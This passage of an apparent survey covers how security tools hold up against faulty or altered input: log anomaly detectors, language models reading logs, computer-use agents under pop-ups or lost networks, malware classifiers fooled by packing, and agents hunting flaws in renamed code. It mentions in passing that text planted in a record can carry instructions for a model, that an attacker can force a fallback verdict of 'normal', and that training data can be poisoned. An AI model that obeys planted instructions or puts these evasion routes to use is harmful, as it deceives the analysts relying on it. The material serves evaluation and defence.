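| `Connection from 10.0.0.7` | A | `Connection from 10.0.0.7` | A |
| `Password accepted for maria` | B | `User maria authenticated by password` | E (new) |
| `Session opened for maria` | C | `Session opened for maria` | C |
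| `Session closed for maria` | D | `Session closed for maria` | D |

The detector was trained on thousands of sessions with the sequence A, B, C, D, and now it receives A, E, C, D. If it works by predicting the next template, it predicts B after A and raises an alarm at every login. If it counts templates, the result may be worse. Its input has one position for each known template and none for E, so the counts change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1, 1), which matches a session opened without a password.

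When a software update rewords a log line, the new line is a correct record, but the parser may mistake an old event for a new one. Such rewording is common. Le and Zhang cite a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of logs had changed in the latest version. A parser can also invent events without any update. If it treats user names as fixed words, `Session opened for maria` and `Session opened for tomas` become two templates, and every new employee's session produces an event the detector has never seen. *LogICL* (2025) identifies this kind of error as a source of false "unseen" formats.

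### Injecting altered lines

LogRobust, a detector from 2019, addressed the problem by representing each template by its meaning. It uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. LogRobust combines the vectors of a template's words into one, giving more weight to distinctive words. In the example, template E contains "authenticated" and "password", so its vector should be close to B's, and the model can classify the session much as before. But `Password rejected for maria` shares more words with B than E does, so the method depends on the vectors for "accepted" and "rejected" being very different.

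According to Vervaet's *MoniLog* (2023), LogRobust's developers tested it on copies of the HDFS logs in which they had altered up to 20% of the events. Some alterations imitated parsing mistakes or changes to the program's wording, while duplicated or shuffled lines imitated noise and delay. Le and Zhang report that LogRobust had an F1 score of 0.99 on the original data and 0.89 to 0.96 on the altered copies. Vervaet objects that abnormal lines made up half of the training set. Real logs contain few anomalies, and a model trained on so many may learn to recognise those particular ones instead of learning what normal operation looks like.

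Hadadi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM meets ML*, ran a harsher test. They deleted, duplicated or shuffled lines in up to 30% of HDFS test sequences, choosing lines whose loss was unlikely to turn a normal sequence into an abnormal one. They also removed every test sequence that had an exact copy in the training data. Without this step, 69% to 93% of the altered test sets would have been copies. These are the F1 scores:

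| Detector | Unaltered | 5% altered | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogRobust | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| DeepLog | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| LightAD | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| FlexLog | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

LightAD picks the best of three fairly simple models for each dataset. Hadadi and colleagues' FlexLog averages the predictions of such models with those of a language model fine-tuned on logs. They left out HitAnomaly, a detector that came after LogRobust, because its code was not available. Their results therefore don't show how it compares with LogRobust below or above 20%, where the 2019 test stopped.

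At 30%, LogRobust still detected 95% of the abnormal sequences, but its precision fell from 96% to 49%, so about half its alarms were false. One likely reason is that word vectors help with reworded lines, but these alterations changed only which lines appeared and in what order. Removing duplicates may also explain why the scores are so much lower than in 2019.

LogRobust did much better on another set of logs, from the data-processing system Spark. When Hadadi and colleagues reworded templates at a rate of 30%, its F1 fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. Deleting and shuffling lines in the same logs did equally little harm, so the word vectors may not explain the small drop. Some of these sequences contain more than 1,800 templates, and many of the alterations changed only one line or one word, so most of the evidence remained.

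### Real updates and unfamiliar attacks

Hadadi and colleagues also trained the detectors on logs from version 2 of Spark and tested them on logs from version 3. This allows a comparison between injected changes and a real upgrade:

| Detector | Spark 2, unaltered | Spark 2, 30% reworded | Spark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogRobust | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Convolutional network | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
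| LightAD | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| FlexLog | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| DeepLog | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

For every detector in the table, the upgrade lowered the score more than the injected changes did. FlexLog raised almost no false alarms on Spark 3 but missed about a fifth of the anomalies. A similar upgrade of Hadoop, another data-processing system, was much easier to handle, and the first four detectors all scored at least 0.93. An injection test can therefore underestimate the effect of a real update, and results from one update do not reliably predict results from another.

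Only one dataset in this study consists of attacks, recorded as the requests that programs make to the Linux operating system. When Hadadi and colleagues tested the detectors on types of attack that were new to the detectors, LogRobust's average F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.49, LightAD's from 0.82 to 0.68 and FlexLog's from 0.79 to 0.70. Like Zaro's tests with withheld attack families, this test measures how well detectors generalise, not how they handle damaged records.

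FlexLog's language model sometimes returns no usable label for a log sequence. The software then queries the model up to five more times and, if that fails, classifies the sequence as normal to spare operators false alarms. This may be sensible for a team that maintains disks, but it is risky for a security team, because an attacker who can keep the model from returning a usable label can get malicious activity classified as normal.

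### What parsing errors do to a detector

Parsers can split a single event into several templates or merge different events into one template. Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, found many examples of both mistakes in the logs of two supercomputers, BGL and Thunderbird. Drain, a widely used parser, gave different templates to two lines about the state of a memory register that should have shared one. Le and Zhang counted about 80% extra events from this kind of splitting on BGL.

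The other mistake is to merge different events, which loses information the detector needs, whereas splitting tends to cause false alarms. On BGL, `machine check enable` is normal and `machine check interrupt` is a fault, but Drain reduced both to `machine check *`. A detector that sees only this template can't tell the two events apart.

Le and Zhang then measured the effect on two detectors, LogRobust and one that counts templates. The counting detector had an F1 of 0.46 on BGL and 0.50 on Thunderbird with Drain, but only 0.29 and 0.17 with another parser, Spell. They also corrected the parsing errors on BGL by hand, replacing each wrong template with the closest one from a list of true templates. F1 rose by an average of 29% for the counting detector and 25% for LogRobust. This is stronger evidence that parsing errors harm detection than a comparison of parsers, because only the errors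 changed. LogRobust's improvement also shows that its word vectors did not make it immune to these errors.

Their 2022 study combined five detectors with four parsers. These are the F1 scores on BGL, where each sequence covers an hour of logs:

| Detector | Drain | Spell | AEL | IPLoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.427 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.700 |
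| PLELog | 0.744 | 0.476 | 0.744 | 0.521 |
| LogRobust | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.833 |
| Convolutional network | 0.908 | 0.979 | 0.945 | 0.948 |

DeepLog flagged about 56% of the normal sequences here whichever parser it used, so its apparently perfect robustness does not mean it worked well. On Spirit, a set of logs from another supercomputer, its false-alarm rate varied with the parser, from about 46% with Spell to 90% with Drain and 100% with AEL. With AEL it flagged every sequence, but its F1 was still 0.584 because 41% of the test sequences were abnormal.

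Le and Zhang attribute the pattern to the kind of parsing error. Drain often produces extra templates, which disrupt DeepLog and LogAnomaly because both predict the next template. The other three detectors use word vectors and cope better with extra templates, but they can fail when a parser loses the meaning of a line. Le and Zhang conclude that detectors that use the meaning of log lines handle parsing errors better. This holds for LogRobust and the convolutional network, but the score of PLELog, which also uses meaning, dropped from 0.744 to 0.476 when Spell replaced Drain.

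No parser was best for every detector. With Drain, LogRobust got its highest score on BGL and the convolutional network got its lowest. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* (2025) cites a study that may explain why a parser's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well a detector will work. Three standard measures of parsing accuracy had no significant correlation with detection accuracy, which instead correlated with whether the parser gave normal and abnormal lines different templates. A parser can therefore make many mistakes without harming detection, as long as it doesn't merge normal and abnormal lines into one template, as happened with `machine check *`.

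Parsing errors also waste analysts' time by causing false alarms. *DeepParse* (2026) presents a parser of the same name that uses a language model to write its rules for recognising variable values. It reports that replacing Drain with this parser raised the F1 of a detector that read authentication logs only from 0.912 to 0.947, but cut false alarms from 147 to 96 a day. On configuration logs, false alarms fell from 211 to 123 a day. The parser's developers labelled the anomalies themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

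All these scores depend on how the tester groups the lines. With Drain on BGL, LogRobust had an F1 of 0.967 for one-hour sequences but 0.753 for sequences of 20 lines. That difference is larger than any between parsers for LogRobust in the table.

### Detection without a parser

A detector could avoid parsing errors by working from the raw log lines. Le and Zhang built NeuralLog to do this in 2021. It removes numbers and punctuation from each line and splits rare words into familiar pieces, so that `datablockscanner` becomes "data", "block", "scan" and "ner". The language model BERT turns the pieces into one vector per line, and a second network classifies the sequence of vectors as normal or anomalous.

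On BGL, F1 was 0.46 when the second network received only the index numbers of Drain's templates, 0.90 when BERT encoded the text of those templates, and 0.98 when BERT encoded the original lines. Most of the gain therefore came from using the meaning of the words, and the parser's remaining errors lowered F1 by 0.08. On Thunderbird, the three scores were 0.73, 0.90 and 0.96.

NeuralLog did less well in the later tests by Hadadi and colleagues. It withstood the altered HDFS sequences (0.93 at 30%), but on Spark 2 it scored only 0.78 even with unaltered sequences. Removing numbers can also hide signs of an attack. Vervaet gives the example of two lines that differ only in the amount of data sent, 138 bytes in one and 745,675,869 in the other. NeuralLog would reduce both to the same words, although the second might record a theft. *LogICL* therefore keeps values such as network addresses when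 it skips the parser. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) also uses a language model to read log entries directly, in this case to find long-running attacks, so that no intermediate step discards detail.

*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) suggests that using the meaning of log templates improves detection, but that results still depend on the parser. It compares two detectors on BGL that use the same tree-based model, XGBoost. One counts templates and the other uses their meaning. Across four parser settings, the counting detector had an average precision between 0.43 and 0.46, and the meaning-based one between 0.62 and 0.74. Average precision summarises precision over all alarm thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The meaning-based detector scored higher in every setting, but its score varied more with the parser.

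The test period affected the scores more than the parser did. The counting detector scored 0.90 and the meaning-based one 0.84 when trained on the first half of the logs and tested on the next tenth. One period later, they scored 0.38 and 0.66. Between those periods, the share of anomalies rose from 1.3% to 10.8% and the vocabulary also changed, so these results don't show how much of the difference in scores came from new wording.

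### Language models under noise

In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama2-7B to detect anomalies and tested it with structural noise in the logs, noise in the meaning of the lines, and wrong training labels. F1 stayed high at noise levels of 5%, 15% and 25%, and structural noise did the least harm. Wrong labels can reduce F1 even at low rates, however, and *LogCDM* (2026) reports a loss of 0.03 to 0.05 from 1% mislabelled data.

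That last result may reflect the datasets as much as the model. Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, trained a detector with different kinds of information from public logs. Information about which events occurred contributed most to detection, while their order and timing added little. If detection doesn't depend on the order of the lines, shuffling them can't reduce accuracy much. An attack made up of ordinary actions in an unusual order would be a harder test.

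Li and colleagues also give each model a noise score:

$$E_{\text{noise}} = 100\left(1 - \frac{|F1_{\text{clean}} - F1_{\text{noisy}}|}{F1_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

This score is the relative drop described earlier, converted to a score out of 100, except that an improvement under noise also lowers it. A model that was given no further training and only asked to reason step by step got the highest possible score. Its average F1 on clean logs was 61%, compared with 99% for the best models. Like any measure of a drop, the score means little unless the clean F1 is reported with it.

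### Language models that read records for analysts

Security teams can also use language models to summarise logs, explain alerts and look for the cause of an incident. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of research on language models for log analysis, lists hallucination as a risk, meaning that a model's output presents invented details as fact. Faulty records could increase this risk, because a language model can fill a gap in its input with an event that never happened, while a classifier's error is limited to a wrong label.

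A useful test would start from an incident with a known answer and damage its records. Suppose an analyst asks whether anyone used Maria's account from abroad on Sunday night:

| What the tester changes | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Deletes the login records from 2 to 4 a.m. | The gap, and no conclusion about those hours |
| Makes the firewall log show a blocked connection and the server log a successful login over it | Both records, and the fact that they conflict |
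| Garbles the timestamps | The events, without a claim about their order |

The tester could then count how many answers mention the fault and how many include a detail that appears in no record. Measuring only accuracy would miss both, because a model can guess the right conclusion even when the records don't support it. Testers need to do the same with threat reports, which describe attackers and their methods, for instance by supplying two reports that attribute one attack to different groups. Anyone who can get text into a record, such as by choosing a user name, can also try to insert instructions for the model.

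When a language model replies in free text, testers usually have a program extract the verdict, and this program can fail to recognise a correct reply in an unexpected format. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) examines this failure in tests of language models on security logs. The scoring program finishes without crashing but reports an accuracy that is too low, and nobody notices without reading the original replies. The paper's evaluation set has only 50 examples, enough to show that the problem exists but too few for reliable figures on each class of log.

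Damaged records may change the format of a model's reply as well as its content. If the scoring program counts replies without a valid label as wrong, accuracy could fall because of the format alone. Leaving those replies out can inflate a model's score. Li and colleagues did this for the setups that rely on prompts alone, so a model that gave no usable answer to the hardest logs would not be penalised. A test report should state the share of unusable replies separately for clean and damaged records.

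### Agents in a faulty environment

Some language models act on a computer as well as reading from it. Such an agent looks at a picture of the screen, clicks or types, looks at the result and continues until it considers the task finished. An error can therefore enter at any step and affect everything that follows. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, define the corruption robustness of an agent as its average success when ordinary faults disturb this process:

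$$R_{\text{corr}} = \mathbb{E}_{C_i,\,(x,y)}\Bigl[\mathcal{R}\bigl(s_{\text{end}} = y \mid x,\ C_i(\mathcal{S}),\ C_i(\mathcal{O}),\ \mathcal{A},\ C_i(\mathcal{T})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the result the user wants, and $s_{\text{end}}$ is the state the agent leaves the computer in. The reward $\mathcal{R}$ lies between 0 and 1. A corruption $C_i$ can change the state of the computer ($\mathcal{S}$), what the agent observes ($\mathcal{O}$) or what happens between one step and the next ($\mathcal{T}$), but not the actions available to the agent ($\mathcal{A}$). Like Hendrycks and Dietterich's score for images, this measure is an average rather than a worst case.

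The benchmark applies nine corruptions to 369 existing tasks, which makes 3,321 in all. Five disturb the view, such as pop-up windows or a changed screen resolution. Two are unexpected operations, such as an accidental click, and two are faults in the environment: a lost network connection and a demand for a login. The best of nine existing agents and models was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built to operate computers. Sun and colleagues also trained it further on corrupted tasks and added an "onlooker", a second model that checks the environment before the start and notes every change during the task:

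| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | With training and onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-up windows | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Login demanded | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Lost network | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| **Average of all nine corruptions** | **18.1%** | **22.3%** |

Sun and colleagues report an average success rate of 18.74% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but that average includes the result without corruption. Pop-ups more than halved the success rate, while marks on the screen hardly affected it. The added training and the onlooker raised the average by 4.2 points, but they also raised success on clean tasks by 3.6 points, so much of the gain came from a better agent overall. The general-purpose models did worse. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, completed 11% of the clean tasks, while GPT-4o completed 5% and Claude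 3.7 Sonnet 4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about newer ones.

The failures recorded in AgentHijack are more informative than the rates. Without a network connection, UI-TARS-1.5-7B kept repeating actions that could not work. When an accidental click opened a menu, it switched to the menu instead of continuing to create a file. When a window closed unexpectedly, it treated this as a result of its last action. An agent that investigates alerts could make the same mistakes, but AgentHijack tests everyday computer work, not security. Its reward also depends on whether the computer ends in the state the user wanted, so an agent that stops at an unexpected login page and asks a person for help would normally score zero, although a security team might want it to do that.

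## Do malware and code analysers keep their verdict when a program is rewritten?

A tester can rewrite a program thoroughly without changing what it does, then run both versions to compare their behaviour. If they behave the same way, an analyser that judges behaviour should give both the same verdict. This test is cleaner than shuffling the lines of a log, where the tester has to judge whether the result still describes a normal session.

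Take this short function in the programming language C, which greets a user:

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char copy[8];
    strcpy(copy, name);
    printf("Hello %s", copy);
}
```

The variable `copy` has room for eight characters, and the last one has to mark the end of the text. The function never checks the length of the name, so a name of more than seven letters runs past the end of `copy` and overwrites whatever the computer stores next to it. Programmers call this flaw an out-of-bounds write. Now a tester renames the two variables:

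```c
void greet(char *v1) {
    char v2[8];
    strcpy(v2, v1);
    printf("Hello %s", v2);
}
```

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, normally produces the same instructions from both versions. An analyser that finds the flaw only in the first version must have relied on the names.

This is an example of metamorphic testing, in which testers check how the outputs for related inputs compare instead of checking each output against a known right answer. For an analyser $f$ and a set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations that preserve behaviour, the requirement is

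$$f(T(p)) = f(p) \quad \text{for every program } p \text{ and every } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

If the two verdicts differ, the tester knows that one is wrong, but not which. An analyser that calls every program flawed would pass this or any other stability test, so the tester should add a third version that fixes the flaw by rejecting long names, and require the verdict to change.

No general procedure can decide whether any two programs behave identically, so testers choose transformations that should preserve behaviour and then check the result. *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of how language models reason about flaws, applies 26 such transformations to small, self-contained test programs, because automatic changes to large projects could easily alter the flaw. It first removes comments and names that reveal the answer, such as a comment reading "FLAW", because a model might otherwise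 rely on them instead of analysing the code.

### Damaged, repackaged and disguised files

Malware classifiers usually work on finished program files rather than source code. Many use static analysis, which means that they examine the file without running it. Their features include the file's size, the text inside it, the system functions it calls and the fields of its header, the part that tells the operating system how to load the program. A file can change for several reasons, and the expected behaviour depends on the reason:

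| What happened | Does the program work as before? | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| An interrupted download cut the file short, or a disk error garbled its header | Usually not | A report of the damage, and a verdict only if enough of the file is left |
| The developer compressed the file or used a different compiler | Yes | The same verdict |
| Someone altered a malicious program to avoid detection | Yes, or the attack fails | The same verdict |

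The metamorphic requirement doesn't cover damaged files, because their behaviour has changed. Developers have to decide, for example, whether half of a malicious file still counts as malicious. It can't run, but it may be evidence that someone tried to infect the computer.

A classifier can also learn from the damage itself. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes EMBER2024, a public collection of 3.2 million labelled files whose features include the warnings and errors that occur when software parses a Windows program. These features can reveal that a file is damaged, but if most damaged files in the training data are malicious, a classifier may learn to flag a harmless file whose download was interrupted. The detection model released with EMBER2024 detects 94.48% of malicious files at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but this figure does not separate damaged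 files from intact ones. None of the studies in this section tests classifiers on truncated files. A tester could truncate harmless and malicious files at the same points and count refusals as well as verdicts.

### How a classifier learns that packing means malice

Packing has received far more attention. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores the original in memory when the program runs. Software companies use packers to make downloads smaller and protect code from copying, while malware authors use them to hide code from static analysis.

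*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) tested whether models had learned the rule "packing = malicious", an easy mistake because most packed files in the training data were malware. The researchers used UPX, a popular packer, on both the harmless and the malicious files in their test set and scanned them again. Apart from the unpacking step, the programs did exactly what they had done before.

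Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) studied the problem on a larger scale in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. They collected 50,724 Windows programs and labelled them mainly by how they behaved when run. They then packed these programs with widely used packers, producing another 341,444 files, and trained random forests on various mixtures of the files.

In the first training mixture, all the malicious files were packed and all the harmless ones were not. The resulting random forest wrongly flagged many packed harmless programs as malicious. In another experiment, the harmless training files were packed with one group of packers and the malicious files with a different group. The forest trained on these files labelled anything packed with the first group harmless and anything packed with the second malicious, whatever the program did.

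Packing did not make classification impossible, though. When the training data contained more packed harmless files, spread evenly over the packers, both kinds of error stayed fairly low. Most packers leave some of the original file readable, and the forest could use these remains, although they did not necessarily have anything to do with malicious behaviour. It did much worse on packers that it had not met in training:

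| Packer left out of training | False-alarm rate on its files |
|---|---|
| tElock | 43.65% |
| PECompact | 47.49% |
| kkrunchy | 83.06% |

A random forest trained on all the packers in the laboratory files also missed 41.98% of the packed malware from real use. When Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted every program completely, the forest could not distinguish harmless programs from malicious ones. A better model would not fix this, because the encrypted file contains no readable trace of what the program does. The system has to unpack the program, run it in isolation or give no verdict.

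A classifier's false alarms on packed files can go unnoticed when few of the harmless test files are packed. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of unpacked harmless programs and 45% of packed ones. If only 2% of the harmless test files are packed, its overall false-alarm rate is about 1.9%. A company with 10,000 harmless programs, half of them packed, would get 2,300 false alarms, a rate of 23%. That share is realistic, since Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in up to half of the harmless files that a security vendor had analysed for its customers.

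Commercial products made the same mistake. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. More than ten products flagged 564 of the 613. VirusTotal also had six machine-learning products that used only static features, and at least five of these flagged 553. The products have changed since 2020, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but anyone can repeat the test with little effort.

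### What newer studies of packing add

Newer data sets can contain many packed harmless programs. In the 200,000 files used by *ViPER* (2026), a malware detector that turns files into images, 76.2% of the malicious files and 73.1% of the harmless ones were packed, according to a tool that recognises known packers and installers. Packing alone therefore does very little to help a classifier trained on these files tell malicious files from harmless ones.

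A classifier's verdict could still depend on the packer used. *EMBER2024* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, lists its ten most common packer labels. UPX, VMProtect and Themida account for 82% of those labels, so a classifier trained on the collection has comparatively few examples of the others. Leaving out one packer at a time, as Aghakhani and colleagues did, is therefore a sensible test.

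Researchers disagree about how much packing matters overall. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) compared malware families and concluded that common packers had a limited effect on classifiers that use static features. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) disputes this. Correcting mistakes in identifying the packer made it possible to recover more of the original program, and classification improved across several methods. Both findings can be right, because a classifier may do reasonably well on the readable remains of a packed file and better still on the unpacked program, a gain that only the second study measured.

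In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) examined which features a classifier uses when packing is no longer a reliable sign of malware. They trained a neural network on six mixtures of 8,792 files from Aghakhani and colleagues' collection. Half of each mixture was malicious and always packed, while the share of packed programs in the harmless half rose from 0% to 100% across the mixtures. They then built simple decision trees that imitated the network, and they looked up the most important features in the files.

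When the data contained no packed harmless files, the network's most important feature was usually the text "QQSV", which appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. These letters are four machine instructions read as text, which Mohammed and Zhang traced to Microsoft's compiler. Packing had hidden the same instructions in most of the malware. When the researchers added packed harmless files, the network relied instead on traces of digital certificates, which identify a program's publisher. In one run, a certificate pattern occurred in 2,353 of 3,517 packed harmless files but only 155 of 4,396 malicious ones.

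The network's accuracy was above 90% in every mixture, so the switch from one shortcut to another did not show up in that measure. Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85% to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. This estimate depends on their judgement of each feature and on decision trees that only approximate the network. They did not recompile any program and scan it again. Such a test would show directly whether the network flags a harmless program as suspicious when its developer changes compilers or releases it without a certificate.

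### Why the altered file must still run

Many robustness tests change a program's feature values directly instead of rewriting the program. As with the altered network flows, this may produce a combination of values that no real file could have.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes between the feature space, which contains lists of numbers, and the problem space, which contains real objects such as program files. Let $\phi$ be the software that computes the features of a program $p$. The two tests then compare the original verdict $f(\phi(p))$ with different things:

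$$\text{feature space: } f(\phi(p) + \delta) \qquad\qquad \text{problem space: } f(\phi(T(p)))$$

In the problem space, $T(p)$ must be a real file that still runs and does what $p$ did. A change to a real file also affects features nobody meant to change, which the 2019 paper calls side-effect features. Packing, for example, can alter the file's size, its visible system functions and the apparent randomness of its bytes at once.

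Robustness scores from altered feature values can therefore be too low if the classifier fails only on files that can't exist, or too high if the tester allows only small changes. Real transformations can be very large. Packing, for example, rewrites most of a file but leaves the program's behaviour intact, so no sensible limit on the size of $\delta$ would include it. Mathematical proofs that a verdict holds for all small changes to the features don't cover such transformations either.

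### Can rewriting be evidence of intent?

An analyser may be right to react to packing. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) accepts that obfuscation, the deliberate disguising of code, may itself indicate malware, but adds that detecting packing is not enough to infer malice.

How strongly packing suggests malware depends on how often harmless programs are packed. Suppose one program in 100 is malicious. At the packing rates in the *ViPER* data, learning that a program is packed raises the probability that it is malicious from 1% to about 1.04%. If 75% of malware and 50% of harmless software were packed, as in the worst case that Aghakhani and colleagues found, it would rise to about 1.5%. The use of a particular packer can be stronger evidence. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study of three million downloads in which some packers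 appeared only on malware, although malicious and harmless programs shared more than half of the 69 packers.

A test can separate legitimate use of this evidence from fragility if the tester packs harmless and malicious programs with the same packers. The tester's choice of packer then reveals nothing about the original author's intentions. These figures are invented:

| Share of files flagged | Classifier A | Classifier B |
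|---|---|---|
| Malicious, unpacked | 95% | 95% |
| Malicious, packed | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless, unpacked | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless, packed | 85% | 3% |

Classifier B can still tell malicious programs from benign ones after packing, although its detection rate falls by five points. Classifier A's detection rate rises by four points, which makes it the more robust of the two by that measure alone, but it flags nearly everything that is packed.

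The tester should then take files found in real use, whose authors chose the packers themselves, and check whether information about packing raises the detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. If it does, the classifier may reasonably use that information, as long as the classifier can still tell harmless from malicious files that share a packer.

Developers can also check whether a program is packed separately from whether it is malicious. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) treats packing detection as a first step, after which the system can unpack the file or run it in isolation before giving a verdict. This first step needs its own robustness test. Many tools look for bytes that seem random, and *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports that a threshold used in industry wrongly marked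 many ordinary, unpacked programs as packed.

### Language models that look for flaws

The objection about intent is weak when an analyser looks for flaws rather than malice. The `greet` function has an out-of-bounds write regardless of who wrote it or how they named the variables.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight language models on 228 pieces of code, including flawed programs and their repaired versions. They rewrote 12 programs in seven trivial ways, such as substituting random names, adding spaces and inserting code that never runs. Another 66 versions contained misleading names or library functions that looked dangerous or reassuring without changing the right answer. Such changes led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for Google's PaLM2 and 17% for GPT-4.

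The results depended on the prompt. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4 did not change any right answer to a wrong one across 84 trivially changed programs. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis without examples, it did so for 12 of them. Even with worked examples, GPT-4 went from right to wrong in five of nine cases where the code called a protective function in a way that did not remove the flaw.

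CodeLlama 34B, a smaller model, also kept all its right answers after trivial changes to the code under the simplest prompt. But in a separate check of two programs with that prompt, it called both the flawed and the repaired version of each one vulnerable, so it may have been answering "yes" regardless of the code. Misleading names also affected it. When Ullah and colleagues named an unsafe function as if it were safe, CodeLlama changed from right to wrong in 9 of 12 cases.

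A model can also keep the right verdict but explain it wrongly. When the researchers added a risky library function but used it safely, GPT-4's verdict became wrong in two of 12 cases under the simplest prompt, and its explanation became wrong in seven.

Testers also have to allow for chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. With one prompt, GPT-4 found the flaw in one program in only eight of ten identical requests, even at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable. At that rate, two requests about unchanged code would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester who sent each version once could easily mistake such a disagreement for an effect of renaming. Testers can avoid this mistake by sending every version, including the original, several times and comparing how often the model finds the flaw in each.

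*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 later models and two coding agents on rewritten code in four programming languages. Rewriting often made vulnerability detection worse, but sometimes improved it by removing misleading clues. Models with fewer than eight billion parameters were especially unstable. Models built to reason at length did better on the original code but were more sensitive to rewriting.

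### Agents and rewritten code in 2026

Newer systems include agents that can search a whole project and try inputs until one makes the program crash, rather than only answering yes or no. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave agents projects with known flaws. An agent succeeded only if it produced an input that crashed the flawed version and not the repaired one, so it could not succeed by calling everything flawed. After rewriting a project, the researchers recompiled it, ran its own tests and confirmed that an input known to trigger the flaw still did so.

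They propose such rewriting as a way to slow down attackers' agents, but the results apply equally to an agent that a company uses to check its own code. These are the success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, running in the company's Codex software:

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Layout changed | 66.7% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Code that never runs added | 53.3% |
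| Variables and other items renamed | 23.3% |
| Everyday maintenance edits (average of 21 kinds) | 36.8% |

The rates for individual rewrites are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 runs each, so the small differences for layout and comments could be due to chance. The drop after renaming is far too large to be chance. However, Zhu and colleagues mention confusing names, so their renaming test may have been harsher than replacing `name` with `v1`.

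The maintenance edits are routine changes, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function. Zhu and colleagues became interested in them after noticing that agents could find a flaw in one version of a project and miss it in the next. In one networking library, programmers had moved a few lines into a separate function and left the flaw unchanged, but the agent followed a false lead and ran out of budget without finding it.

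The researchers had chosen tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve in the original code. This favours the original versions, so almost any change should lower success somewhat. That choice can't explain the whole effect, because changing the layout caused no drop. Even with four times the spending budget, success on code with the six most disruptive edits was about 20 points lower than on the original.

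When the researchers told the agent which transformation they had used and let it rewrite the code before analysing it, the agent regained an average of 25.9 points on artificial changes such as renaming, but only 3.5 on maintenance edits. Restoring sensible names is therefore a plausible safeguard against bad names, but it does little for code that programmers have reorganised.

Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4% when the code was edited, though some edits made a flaw easier to find for some combinations. In six tasks examined more closely, about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on edited code ended with an input that triggered no flaw. A company can catch this kind of mistake automatically by running the input, which it can't do when a model gives only a verdict.

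Robustness depends on the agent software as well as the model. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) tested four language models on a related task, repairing software faults, using original and rewritten code. On one set of tasks, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models with one agent program and the most fragile with another. A security team that replaces either the model or the agent software therefore needs to repeat the test.

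## What happens when the errors are in the training data?

A detector can fail on an accurate record if it learned from inaccurate ones. Suppose an intruder spent three months last year slowly copying a company's files to an unfamiliar server at night, and the analysts who prepared the training data didn't notice and labelled those transfers harmless. The detector learns that such transfers are normal. When another intruder does the same this year, the detector labels the theft harmless, even though the sensor captures every packet and the parser works. Checks on incoming records can't catch this error, because the records are correct.

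Training data can go wrong by accident or by design:

| Kind of error | Example | What the detector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Random mislabelling | An analyst occasionally clicks the wrong button | Roughly the right rule, with less certainty |
| Systematic mislabelling | A labelling tool marks every packed program as malicious | The tool's mistake |
| Poisoning | An attacker adds wrong examples that distort the rule | A worse rule for many inputs |
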